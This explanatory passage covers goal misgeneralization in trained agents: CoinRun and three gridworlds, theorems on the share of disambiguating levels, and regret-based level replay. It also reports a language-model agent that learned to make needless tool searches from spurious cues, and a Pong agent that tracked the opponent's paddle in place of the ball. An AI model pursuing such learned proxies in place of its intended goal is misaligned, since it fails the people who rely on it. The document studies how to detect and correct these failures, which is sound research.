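- C is the margin of regret that makes a level count as distinguishing. All the remaining levels are non-distinguishing.

The worrying case is when α, the share of training levels that break the correlation, is close to zero and β, the share of such levels the agent faces later, is close to one.

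Training also rarely finds the very best policy. The theory allows for this with a tolerance, ε, and accepts any policy whose average training return is within ε of the maximum. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 states:

If α ≤ ε, at least one policy whose training return is within ε of the best is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and its deployment return falls short of the best by more than βC.

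The proof constructs such a policy. On non-distinguishing levels, the policy pursues the proxy perfectly, which by definition also earns the best possible return for the intended goal. On distinguishing levels, it acts in one of the ways that are best for the proxy but have a regret greater than C. Write π for this policy and π* for one that is best for the intended goal in every level. Since π can lose at most 1 on a fraction α of the training levels,

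V(π; Λ_train) ≥ V(π*; Λ_train) − α.

In deployment, the same policy loses more than C on a fraction β of the levels and nothing on the rest, so its average shortfall is more than βC.

In a version of CoinRun with α = 0.02 and a coin worth 1 instead of 10, a policy that only pursues the proxy can have an average training return at most 0.02 below the optimum. Training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may therefore stop at that policy. If every deployment level is distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.9 on each, its average return in deployment will be more than 0.9 below the optimum.

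The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. A policy that collects every coin is also within 0.02 of the optimum. Which policy training finds depends on the network and the training algorithm, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theorem. The theorem is therefore compatible with the CoinRun result, in which a share of 2% was enough to make goal failures much rarer.

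Having a share α of distinguishing levels larger than ε does not guarantee that an agent is safe, because the agent could pursue the intended goal in some of those levels and the proxy in others. But an agent within ε of the best training return has an average regret of at most ε/α on the distinguishing training levels.

If ε is 0.02, this limit is 0.2 when the share is 10%. When the share is 2%, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. With a share of 1%, training would have to end within 0.002 of the optimum to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.2. The limit applies in deployment only if the distinguishing levels there come from the same distribution as those in training, which they do in the experiments that follow.

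### Fixed mixtures in three gridworlds

To find out what training does in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, loosely based on environments from the Langosco study. Each maze has one generator for ordinary levels and another for disambiguating ones. The training method, domain randomization, draws new batches of levels from a fixed mixture of the two. The team varied the share from the second generator from 0.001% to 10% and added runs at 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the agents on 256 disambiguating levels.

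| Gridworld | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Disambiguating levels | Share at which misgeneralization stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese on a random free square | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

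In the first two environments, the mouse earns a point for getting the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it earns a point for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Keys are scarce in the ordinary levels, so collecting every key is a good strategy. In the disambiguating levels, the mouse needs only three of the ten keys, and going out of its way for the others delays the reward.

In all three environments, agents trained with a small but nonzero share of disambiguating levels still misgeneralized. They could play the game well, since they earned high returns on ordinary levels. On disambiguating levels, they also scored highly on proxy measures, such as how often the mouse reached the dish.

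The change is more gradual than a single threshold would imply. Cheese in the Corner tested one trained agent from each setting in 122 levels that shared the same maze and differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained on a larger share of disambiguating levels found the cheese in a larger part of the maze. An agent may therefore collect the cheese in some places and still miss it in others, which a designer who tests only a few positions could easily overlook.

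In Keys and Chests, one agent trained only on disambiguating levels, which had many keys and few chests. It was the only agent that did not earn high returns on ordinary levels, which it had never seen. Disambiguating levels can therefore correct an agent's goal when added to ordinary levels, but they can't always replace ordinary levels.

### Why 2% is no general constant

Even among the three gridworlds, the share of training levels that must break the correlation varies tenfold. Cheese on a Dish had the lowest requirement, at 1%, although its designers had tried to make agents especially likely to learn the proxy. The mouse's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's.

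One possible explanation is how much reward the agent loses with each mistake. In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches the dish, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no reward. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that goes to the corner first can still walk back to the cheese before the 128-step limit. Each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.1%, so a 40-step detour loses about 4% of it. In Keys and Chests, collecting too many keys also mainly takes extra time.

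The average loss from pursuing the proxy depends on both the regret and the share of levels that break the correlation, so a smaller regret requires a larger share. This would fit the results, but three environments that also differ in other ways are too few to confirm it.

The stated share can also overstate how much useful training an agent gets. Each square of the gridworld mazes has a 25% chance of being a wall, and nothing guarantees a path from the mouse to the cheese. A level with unreachable cheese gives a return of zero whatever the mouse does, so it can't train the mouse to prefer the cheese to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that such levels in effect lower α. Randomly placed coins in CoinRun have a similar effect when they lie in the agent's path.

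The number of disambiguating levels doesn't explain the differences between the studies. In the gridworld experiments, each parallel copy of the environment ran for 128 steps per round of training. If each copy received a new level every round, 200 million steps would include about 1.56 million levels. At a share of 1%, the agent would meet more than 15,000 disambiguating levels, which wasn't enough in Cheese in the Corner. The CoinRun agents improved greatly with only about 2,000 levels with moved coins, although they could meet the same level many times. At the smallest gridworld share, 0.001%, an agent would meet only about 16 disambiguating levels during training.

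The training settings also differed. Both studies used the same basic algorithm (proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update can change the policy) and mostly trained for 200 million steps, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times higher in the CoinRun experiments. In Cheese on a Dish, much longer training slightly lowered the required share. A figure such as 2% or 10% therefore depends on both the environment and the training settings, including training length.

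The right share of disambiguating levels is hard to choose in advance, so a developer can try several shares and test each agent on separate disambiguating levels that cover as many goal positions as possible. Regret-based environment design is an alternative to raising the share in a fixed mixture, since it can make rare levels more common during training.

### The same arithmetic for classifiers

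Theorem 1 has a simple counterpart in classification. A classifier that relies only on the background gets every minority image wrong but still has high average accuracy. The limit of ε/α also applies, with ε as the overall error rate and α as the minority share. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of all examples and the minority share is 5%, as in Waterbirds, it could be wrong on up to 20% of the minority. If the minority share is 1%, it could be wrong on all of it.

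A classifier's cross-entropy loss, however, has no upper limit for confident errors, whereas an agent that misses the coin forgoes 10 points, no matter how firmly its policy favours the wall. This gives some reason to expect agents to need a larger share of disambiguating cases than classifiers do, but the required share varies too much from task to task in both fields for the evidence to show such a pattern. For example, 5% would be more than enough for agents in Cheese on a Dish but probably too little in Cheese in the Corner.

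Classifiers and gridworld agents can also fail for different reasons. Large classifiers can fail by memorizing their minority images, but memorization could do little for the gridworld agents because they kept training on new levels. Their test levels also came from the same generator as the disambiguating training levels, so agents that failed in testing did so on a kind of level they had trained on.

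The closest classifier parallel is the Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after a single pass through the training data, before it had fitted the minority images. CoinRun is closer to ordinary classifier training in that its 100,000 training levels were fixed, so an agent could in principle have memorized where the moved coins lay. But the agents also improved on test levels with randomly placed coins, where memorized positions would not have helped.

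## How an agent learns from a disambiguating level

The share of disambiguating levels that worked in CoinRun was too small in some of the gridworlds. This may be partly because of how agents receive feedback. A classifier receives the correct label every time it trains on a photograph of a waterbird in a forest. In a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, the agent gets no reward until it touches the coin, and even then the reward doesn't show which of its actions mattered.

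### One episode with a moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with a policy-gradient method. The agent plays, and the method then makes its actions more likely if things went better than expected and less likely if they went worse. In the simplest version, the change to the policy's weights θ is

Δθ ∝ Σ A_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), summed over the steps t of the episode,

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_t in state s_t. A_t is the advantage, meaning the return from that step on minus the return the agent could expect in that state. In actor–critic methods, a component called the critic estimates the expected return, and the policy is the actor.

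Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and lies on a ledge halfway along the level. The critic's estimate is 9 points because the agent usually collects the coin in 9 out of 10 levels. If the agent happens to jump near the ledge and touches the coin, every action in the episode has an advantage of +1, ignoring the small discount for later rewards. The update makes the jump more likely, but also every earlier step to the right. If the agent runs under the ledge to the wall, it gets no points, and every action has an advantage of −9, including the jumps that kept it alive.

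Neither episode on its own singles out the coin. The lesson comes from the contrast between hits and misses. Say the agent hits this coin in a fraction q of its attempts, and the critic has learned to expect 10q points in this level. A hit then has an advantage of 10(1 − q) and a miss has one of −10q. For an action that occurs in every attempt, such as running right at the start, the average effect is

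q · 10(1 − q) − (1 − q) · 10q = 0.

The agent mostly jumps at the ledge in attempts where it hits the coin, so the jump's average effect is positive. If the agent always hits the coin or always misses it, it has no contrasting outcomes to compare and learns nothing new from the level.

### Labels and rewards push differently

In a simple model, the agent at the ledge jumps for the coin with probability p and runs underneath with probability 1 − p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and training adjusts the score z. If a teacher labelled this moment "jump", the cross-entropy loss would be −log p, and training would raise z in proportion to 1 − p. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for touching the coin, its expected reward is p, and training raises z in proportion to p(1 − p).

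| Probability of jumping for the coin | Push from a label | Average push from a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Training on a labeled example changes a classifier most when its prediction is most wrong, so a classifier that relies heavily on the background gets the most correction from minority-group examples. Training on reward changes an agent most when it succeeds half the time, and hardly at all when it almost never succeeds. An agent firmly committed to the proxy therefore learns the least from the levels meant to correct it.

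### The actor and the critic can learn different proxies

An agent can learn from missing the intended goal only if its critic predicted a better outcome, so the critic's errors matter. Langosco and colleagues tested their CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

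The team then gave the level an end wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, even though the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An actor consistent with the critic would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although both used the same visual features from a shared network.

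Unlike this kind of agent, a classifier isn't divided into an actor and a critic. Correcting the agent's critic may not be enough, and the team warns that the agent could misgeneralize even with a critic that has learned the true values. Moving the coin can expose both proxies, but only a test like the permeable wall shows which one the actor follows.

The critic's error can also delay what the agent learns from missing a coin. In the typical episode the team shows, the agent reached the wall after about 35 steps. If it finds no coin there, it can wait until CoinRun's limit of 1,000 steps. But training collected experience in stretches of 256 steps, and this kind of method uses the critic's estimate in place of later rewards. If the critic still predicts a coin at the wall, running past the real one barely lowers the agent's estimated return until training has corrected the critic. Hitting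 the coin, by contrast, brings a reward immediately. This effect is inferred from the training settings, not measured, but it suggests that the agent may learn more from hits than from misses early in training.

### Two hundred episodes in ten thousand

With α at 0.02, 10,000 episodes include about 9,800 ordinary levels and 200 with a moved coin. If the agent reaches the moved coin at a rate q, it gets a reward in 200q of those 200 episodes. At 59%, the rate for Aligned AI's standard agent, 118 episodes are rewarded and 82 are not. At 5%, 10 are rewarded, and at 1%, only 2. A classifier trained on 10,000 images with the same minority share gets the correct labels for all 200 minority images in every pass through the data, whatever it currently predicts.

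In CoinRun, the agent often hits the coin by accident, which may therefore help explain why so few moved coins were enough. A direct test of this hypothesis would keep the share of moved coins fixed and change how easily the agent runs into them, for example by placing them higher.

Research on language models gives this some support. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning teaches a response much more easily if the model already produces it fairly often, because training can only reward responses that the model samples. But it also found that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows.

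The hit rate can't be the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, a hit rate of 59% over many levels doesn't mean that the agent hits each coin 59% of the time. If it always hits coins on the ground and never hits coins on ledges, the average looks favourable, but no single level produces both hits and misses to compare. Second, the Cheese on a Dish gridworld needed only about 1% disambiguating levels, even though a mouse walking straight to the dish should rarely cross the cheese.

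The relevant rate may also be the one early in training, when the agent still moves almost at random and hasn't settled on a proxy. That rate could be quite different from the finished agent's.

### The agent's behaviour selects its data

Unlike a classifier, whose guesses don't change its training set, an agent collects its own experience. α therefore fixes how often the agent meets a moved coin, but not how often it touches one. As the agent gets better at running along the ground, it may touch fewer coins on ledges, which would reduce 200q while α stays the same.

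An agent can create a misleading correlation that nobody built into the environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. It gets 1 point for the correct goal and loses 1 for the wrong one. At first it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, it can tell the colour from its location and forget the signal without losing any reward.

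The team tested the agents in a maze with ice in the middle, which made them slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization, the method used in CoinRun, improved in the icy maze at first, then got worse as they settled into their preferred paths. They had learned the right rule but lost it because their own behaviour no longer produced the cases that required it.

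The formal definition compares what the agent observes with what would happen under an intervention. Write Φ for the features that the agent uses, such as its location. The policy π confounds those features if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ, a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ), a),

or if the same mismatch holds for the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent gets there by its usual route, and do(Φ) means placing it there by any possible route. At the green goal, an agent that follows its habit always gets 1 point. An agent placed there might get 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

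Suau and colleagues also trained agents with a method that reuses stored experience from earlier policies, and found that keeping old experience helps. The agents still did well in the icy maze with 100,000 stored steps, but their performance fell with only the latest 10,000, because the store soon contained little except the habitual paths. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones also protected the agents trained with proximal policy optimization in this maze, but it was not enough in another environment, Key2Door.

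### A built-in correction for rare cases

Policy-gradient training already contains something that resembles upweighting minority examples. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proves that the advantage of action a in state s equals

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ)) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

P(s, a | Φ) is the frequency of state s and action a among all cases that look alike under the features Φ. Q is the expected return after the action, and Q̃ is the average return over the other look-alike cases. The more common a case is, the smaller its advantage, so routine successes have less effect on learning, while rare cases keep nearly their full effect.

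In Key2Door, the agent fetches a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. It gets 1 point for reaching the door with the key and 0 without it, with a small penalty per step. Suppose the agent acts optimally half the time and the network uses only the agent's location. The agent then has the key in 83.2% of its visits to the last position before the door. Moving on to the door has an advantage of 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. An update that used raw returns instead of advantages would give the attempt without the key a weight of 0, so the agent would learn nothing from it.

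When the agent acts optimally 90% of the time, the two advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. But by then it almost never reaches the door without the key, so the strong correction is rarely applied.

Group reweighting changes the loss that training minimizes, while subtracting the critic's estimate leaves the exact average gradient unchanged and affects training only because each update uses a limited sample. In Suau's experiments, agents trained on advantages did well in modified versions of three small gridworlds, and agents trained on raw returns did poorly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most implementations of proximal policy optimization do, removed the benefit in Key2Door. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, so it is unclear how much this effect contributes in a game like CoinRun.

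### Exceptions for recognizable levels

An agent that plays every disambiguating training level perfectly may still not have learned the intended goal. Its policy could detect those levels, pursue the intended goal there, and pursue the proxy everywhere else. Pursuing the proxy loses no reward on the other levels, so this policy can have zero regret throughout training, and further training on the same levels would not correct it.

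Whether that is harmful depends on how the policy recognizes the levels. A policy that goes to any coin it sees before the end is close to what the designer wants. But if the generator also gave every level with a moved coin a desert background, the agent could learn to look for coins only in deserts, and would then run past a coin in a forest.

This resembles a classifier that memorizes its minority images, because both systems get the exceptions right through details unrelated to the intended rule. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which large networks memorized the best action for each observation, even when trained on a collection of generated levels. New levels make individual maps harder to memorize, but they don't prevent the agent from learning the desert rule, because the desert appears in every new disambiguating level too.

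In Keys and Chests, the two kinds of training level are easy to tell apart, because keys are scarce in one and plentiful in the other. An agent that does well on both could be counting the chests it still has to open, or it could have learned a separate routine for each kind. Levels with intermediate numbers of keys would help distinguish these explanations. More generally, a designer can make everything except the goal's position vary in the same way in both kinds of level, and can test the agent on disambiguating levels from a different generator.

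An agent can also earn a perfect score while relying on a proxy in a very simple game. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height nearly always matches the ball's. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) show an agent that reached the maximum score, but when they hid the opponent, it moved the wrong way and missed the ball. It had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Once an agent wins every point, its reward no longer varies, so the reward can't correct this.

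### Needless searches by a language-model agent

The agent in *Spurious Tool Use* is a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that chooses between a web search and a Python interpreter. Its training set had 500 factual questions, for which a search is useful, and 500 mathematics questions from the DeepMath collection, for which Python is useful. In each run, the team added one irrelevant cue to all the questions of one type. The agent got a reward of 1 if another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged its final answer correct, and 0 otherwise.

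Three cues suggested searching: a made-up web-index label, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. After training on the factual questions with one of these cues, the agent answered mathematics questions with and without it. These questions came from DeepMath and from GSM8K, which contains easier word problems that the agent had not trained on. All figures are percentages.

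| Cue | Test set | Searches, without cue → with cue | Accuracy, without cue → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7 → 22.6 | 54.0 → 53.4 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9 → 40.1 | 84.4 → 83.0 |
| Answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 1.7 → 23.4 | 57.4 → 48.8 |
| Answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 0.0 → 9.5 | 93.4 → 81.6 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8 → 9.5 | 57.8 → 56.4 |
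| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2 → 21.3 | 89.2 → 86.4 |

The largest rise in needless searches was 39.2 points. For an agent trained without any cue, the rise was at most 1.8 points in the same tests, so the extra searches came mainly from what the other agent had learned about the cue.

The reverse experiment had no clear effect. The team put cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a code notebook, on the mathematics questions and looked for needless Python calls on factual questions. These calls increased only slightly, and by about as much in agents trained without the cue. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The team suggests that an agent ties a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well.

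The cue's meaning also matters. When the programming cues accompanied the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The model probably already associated web-index labels with searching before this training. These results come from one training run per condition on a single model, so the link with competence is plausible but not established.

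### When following the proxy costs nothing

In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin gets no reward. A needless search often doesn't lower the reward, because the agent can ignore the result and still answer correctly. A mathematics question that contains the search cue is therefore disambiguating only if searching lowers the reward, even though it resembles a minority example.

Accuracy was lower with the cue in all six comparisons, but the size of the loss didn't track the number of extra searches. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. If the searches caused that whole loss, each extra search meant about 0.04 fewer correct answers on average. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy by 11.8 points with far fewer extra searches, so something besides searching probably contributed. On DeepMath, the instruction also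 lowered accuracy by 5.2 points in an agent that had never seen it in training.

The lack of a penalty for searching is especially important with this training method, which has no critic. The method samples eight attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero, even if half the attempts included a pointless search.

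Adding counterexamples did help, though, once there were enough of them. Using the answer-tag instruction, *Spurious Tool Use* varied what share of the training questions containing the cue needed no search. The figures are the increases in needless searches, in percentage points.

| Counterexamples among questions with the cue | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
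| 20% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappeared when the share was between 20% and 30%. This share is comparable to α in CoinRun because every CoinRun level has a right-hand end and so contains the cue. The language-model agent needed a much higher share than the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun. It also trained for only 30 steps of 64 questions each, about two passes through the data, so it saw few counterexamples in total.

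Counterexamples may have worked even though searching had little downside, because the agent searched on less than 1% of mathematics questions before training. Most of its correct answers to cue-bearing mathematics questions would then have come without a search, and rewarding them strengthened the habit of not searching. If this is right, the agent started with the equivalent of a very high hit rate. But the sweep covered only the cue with the largest accuracy losses. The web-index label, which reduced accuracy much less, might need more counterexamples.

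*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) also varied the share of misleading examples, in language-model training without reinforcement learning. The experiment used Llama models of three sizes and three methods that learn from fixed examples or preferences. It compared training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples carried a misleading pattern, such as an irrelevant date in every correct answer. Going from 10% to 90% sharply lowered accuracy on some tasks, made little difference on others, and slightly raised it on some mathematics tasks. Two levels are too few to locate a threshold, but the experiment adds to the evidence that no single share works for every task.

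A designer can also change what the reward measures. In a further set of runs with no added counterexamples, *Spurious Tool Use* subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that GPT-5 Nano judged unnecessary. The judge received the question, the type of tool and the agent's input to it. An unnecessary search on a mathematics question therefore lowered the agent's reward even when its final answer was correct. The cue's effect on searches fell to 0.3 points or less in all six comparisons.

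With the cue present, accuracy rose in all six comparisons, for example from 83.0% to 92.8% on GSM8K with the web-index label. Without the cue, accuracy rose or barely changed in five comparisons and fell from 93.4% to 89.2% in the other. All six used only mathematics questions, on which the agent ended up making almost no searches, so they don't show whether the penalty also discouraged searches needed to answer factual questions.

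## Finding and repeating rare disambiguating levels automatically

The counterexamples and the penalty for needless searches helped the language-model agent because researchers knew which habit to correct. Likewise, a designer who moves CoinRun's coins has already guessed that the agent might just head right. Often nobody has guessed which cue a model will rely on. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many training photographs of cartons in ImageNet, the most popular benchmark for image classifiers, carry a previously unnoticed watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

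Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a kind of search that doesn't require guessing the proxy. Whatever the proxy is, an agent that pursues it at the expense of the intended goal has high regret in levels where the two conflict. A program can therefore search for levels with high regret, which depends only on the intended goal and the agent's performance. The program must still be able to reach such levels, and the reward must be correct in them.

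### Training against the worst levels

Minimax expected regret has the same form as group DRO, which trains a classifier on its worst group:

Group DRO: min over w of max over g of L_g(w)

Minimax expected regret: min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is any probability distribution over levels, and G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret under it. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst distribution can put all its weight on the level with the highest regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the training as a two-player game in which an adversary, in practice a program, picks levels to maximize regret and the agent trains on them to reduce it.

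Group DRO needs someone to sort the training images into groups beforehand. In the regret game, every level is in effect its own group, and nobody has to label it. Group DRO also uses the raw loss, whereas regret is the best attainable return minus the agent's return. Three CoinRun levels show why the subtraction matters. Suppose the agent ignores the coin and a faulty generator sometimes seals the coin in solid rock.

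| Level | Best attainable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin on a ledge the agent runs under | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin sealed in rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that looked for low returns would rate the ledge and the rock equally, although only the ledge can teach the agent anything. In Cheese in the Corner, about 18% of the ordinary levels are unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized return, for most training mixtures around 80% of the levels it chose were unsolvable. The agents trained on those levels did badly even in ordinary ones, probably because they so rarely received any reward.

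### Why low worst-case regret rules out the proxy

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states:

If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best achievable.

This holds for any mixture of levels in deployment, as long as the adversary could have chosen the same levels in training. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy sees the whole level, so some policy plays every level as well as possible. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
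2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels.
3. The deployment distribution is one of them, so V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε, with the maximum over all policies π′.

This argument does not depend on α, the share of disambiguating levels in training. In the earlier example for Theorem 1, where ε was 0.02, a nearly optimal policy could lose more than 0.9 per level in deployment. Under Theorem 2, with the same ε, it can lose at most 0.02 on average.

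The theorem describes a policy that training may fail to reach. It also assumes that the adversary always finds the highest regret. If the adversary only gets within η of the highest regret, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises to ε + η. If it never finds a moved coin, η can be nearly the coin's full value, which would make the guarantee useless.

The first step of the proof fails when the agent can't see something that determines the right action. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent but require different turns. A correct turn earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the agent can only guess, and its average regret over the pair stays at 1. The other mazes are worth at most 0.9 points, so regret on them can never reach 1. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, even though the agent can learn nothing more from them, and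 the agent may never learn to solve the other mazes.

A version of the theorem for such cases adds to its bound the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the unavoidable regret in deployment. If the agent faces only ordinary mazes in deployment, this difference is 1, more than the 0.9 points at stake, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Beukman and colleagues propose to hold the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that arises in the highest-regret levels, remove those levels from the adversary's choices, and solve the game again for the rest. In their tests with high unavoidable regret, this clearly outperformed standard regret-based training. The mouse in the three gridworlds always sees the whole maze, so the problem doesn't arise there.

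### Replaying and editing levels

No program can check every possible level, so practical methods keep a store of the worst ones found so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods, with a store of 4,096 levels. Robust prioritized level replay alternates between two kinds of cycle:

1. In a search cycle, the generator draws new levels, a share α of them disambiguating. The current policy plays them without training on them, and the program estimates its regret in each. The store keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
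2. In a replay cycle, the program draws levels from the store, favouring those with high regret. It trains the policy on them and updates their estimates.

There are two search cycles for every replay cycle on average. The second method, ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels"), has one search cycle per replay cycle and adds a third kind:

3. In an edit cycle, which follows every replay, the program makes 12 small random changes to each level just replayed. The policy plays the edited levels, and those with high estimated regret enter the store.

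Suppose the mouse always walks to the corner, and one new maze in a thousand has its cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret is near zero in most of the other mazes. If the program estimates regret accurately, it stores the rare maze and repeats it often in training. Once the mouse learns to fetch the cheese there, its regret falls and other mazes replace that one. ACCEL also produces variants of the maze with different walls or another starting point, which makes it harder for the mouse to succeed by memorizing a single map.

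Replay can repeat only levels that the search has found. If each search cycle draws 256 levels, one for each parallel copy of the environment, a run with 200 million training steps examines about 3.1 million new levels. If 0.001% of them are disambiguating, that is only about 31 levels. ACCEL would find about 16, because it searches half as often, but it can create many more from each one.

Searching for levels makes training slower because the agent plays many levels without training on them. In the two cheese environments, a run with the search took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 minutes for training on a fixed mixture.

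### Estimating regret

Regret depends on the best attainable return, which a program usually doesn't know. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of supplying it:

Estimated regret = highest return achieved so far in the level − current average return

Exact maximum = best attainable return in the level − current average return

To find the exact maximum return in the cheese environments, the program calculates the length d of the shortest path to the cheese; the maximum is 0.999^(d−1). In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. Few realistic tasks allow such a calculation, but the team included it to simulate a better estimator than developers currently have.

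The estimate based on past returns can miss levels that separate a proxy goal from the intended one. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze, the highest return so far is zero, and so is the estimated regret. A maze whose cheese the mouse ignores then gets the same score as a maze whose cheese is walled off. The mouse has to reach the cheese at least once, perhaps by accident, before the program can identify the maze as useful.

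*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead ranks levels by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. The paper cites evidence that two common regret estimators correlate poorly with learnability and that choosing levels directly by learnability often works better.

Learnability and regret can give different scores to the levels that expose a proxy. If a coin is worth 1 and the agent collects it with probability p, exact regret is 1 − p. At a success rate of 1%, regret is 0.99 but learnability is only about 0.01. A search based on learnability could therefore miss the levels where a firmly established proxy does the most damage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this approach had not yet been tested against goal misgeneralization.

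### Results in the gridworlds

In Cheese in the Corner, training on a fixed mixture worked only when about 10% of levels were disambiguating, while every regret-based method worked at 1% and some worked below that. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of these levels tested, down to 0.001%. Replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods, and it did worse as disambiguating levels became rarer.

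More training on a fixed mixture did not make up the difference. In Cheese on a Dish, at the lower shares of disambiguating levels, agents trained on a fixed mixture for 1,500 million steps did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million. Adding copies of the dish's position to the mouse's input, which made the proxy more conspicuous, made agents trained on a fixed mixture much more likely to go for the dish. It did little harm to the regret-based methods, and the adversary kept finding levels where the dish and cheese were apart.

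The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on a fixed mixture. Its adversary did not choose disambiguating levels any more often than the generator produced them. Chests are scarce in those levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return by chance. The highest recorded return is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low as well. ACCEL seems to have made this worse by also multiplying levels that it had ranked wrongly. The same method succeeded when it used the exact maximum return, which suggests that the estimate caused the failure.

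When α is zero, replay has no disambiguating levels to repeat. ACCEL can still succeed, depending on what its edits are allowed to change. In the main experiments, edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so ACCEL could copy a disambiguating level but not create one from an ordinary level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried three other editing rules.

| Effect of ACCEL's edits | Result |
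|---|---|
| Never change whether a level is disambiguating | Multiplied rare levels, but had none to copy at α = 0 |
| Make each edited level disambiguating with probability α | Less robust, because most copies became ordinary levels |
| Apply the second rule to about 65% of edited levels and the first to the rest | In between |
| Redraw the goal's position, or the balance of keys and chests, regardless of α | Filled the store with disambiguating levels even at α = 0 |

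The last rule worked with either way of calculating regret. It also reintroduces some reliance on the designer's knowledge, because someone had to decide that edits may move the cheese. This requires less than knowing the proxy, since a designer can let edits change everything the generator controls and use the search to find which changes matter.

In the test that moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents trained with the better, regret-based methods still missed it in certain positions.

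### Repeating a classifier's errors

Level replay resembles *Just Train Twice*, which repeats the images that a first model got wrong. Neither method requires labels for which training examples are rare. But *Just Train Twice* lists the errors only once, while level replay updates its stored levels throughout training, so it can drop levels the agent has mastered and add levels that expose new weaknesses.

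A list of errors can also include blurred or wrongly labelled photographs, whose labels no classifier could predict from what the image shows. Selecting levels by exact regret leaves out the corresponding levels, because even the best attainable return on them is low.

The classifier has an advantage because its labels reveal an error even on an image it has never classified correctly, while estimated regret stays at zero until the agent has succeeded at least once.

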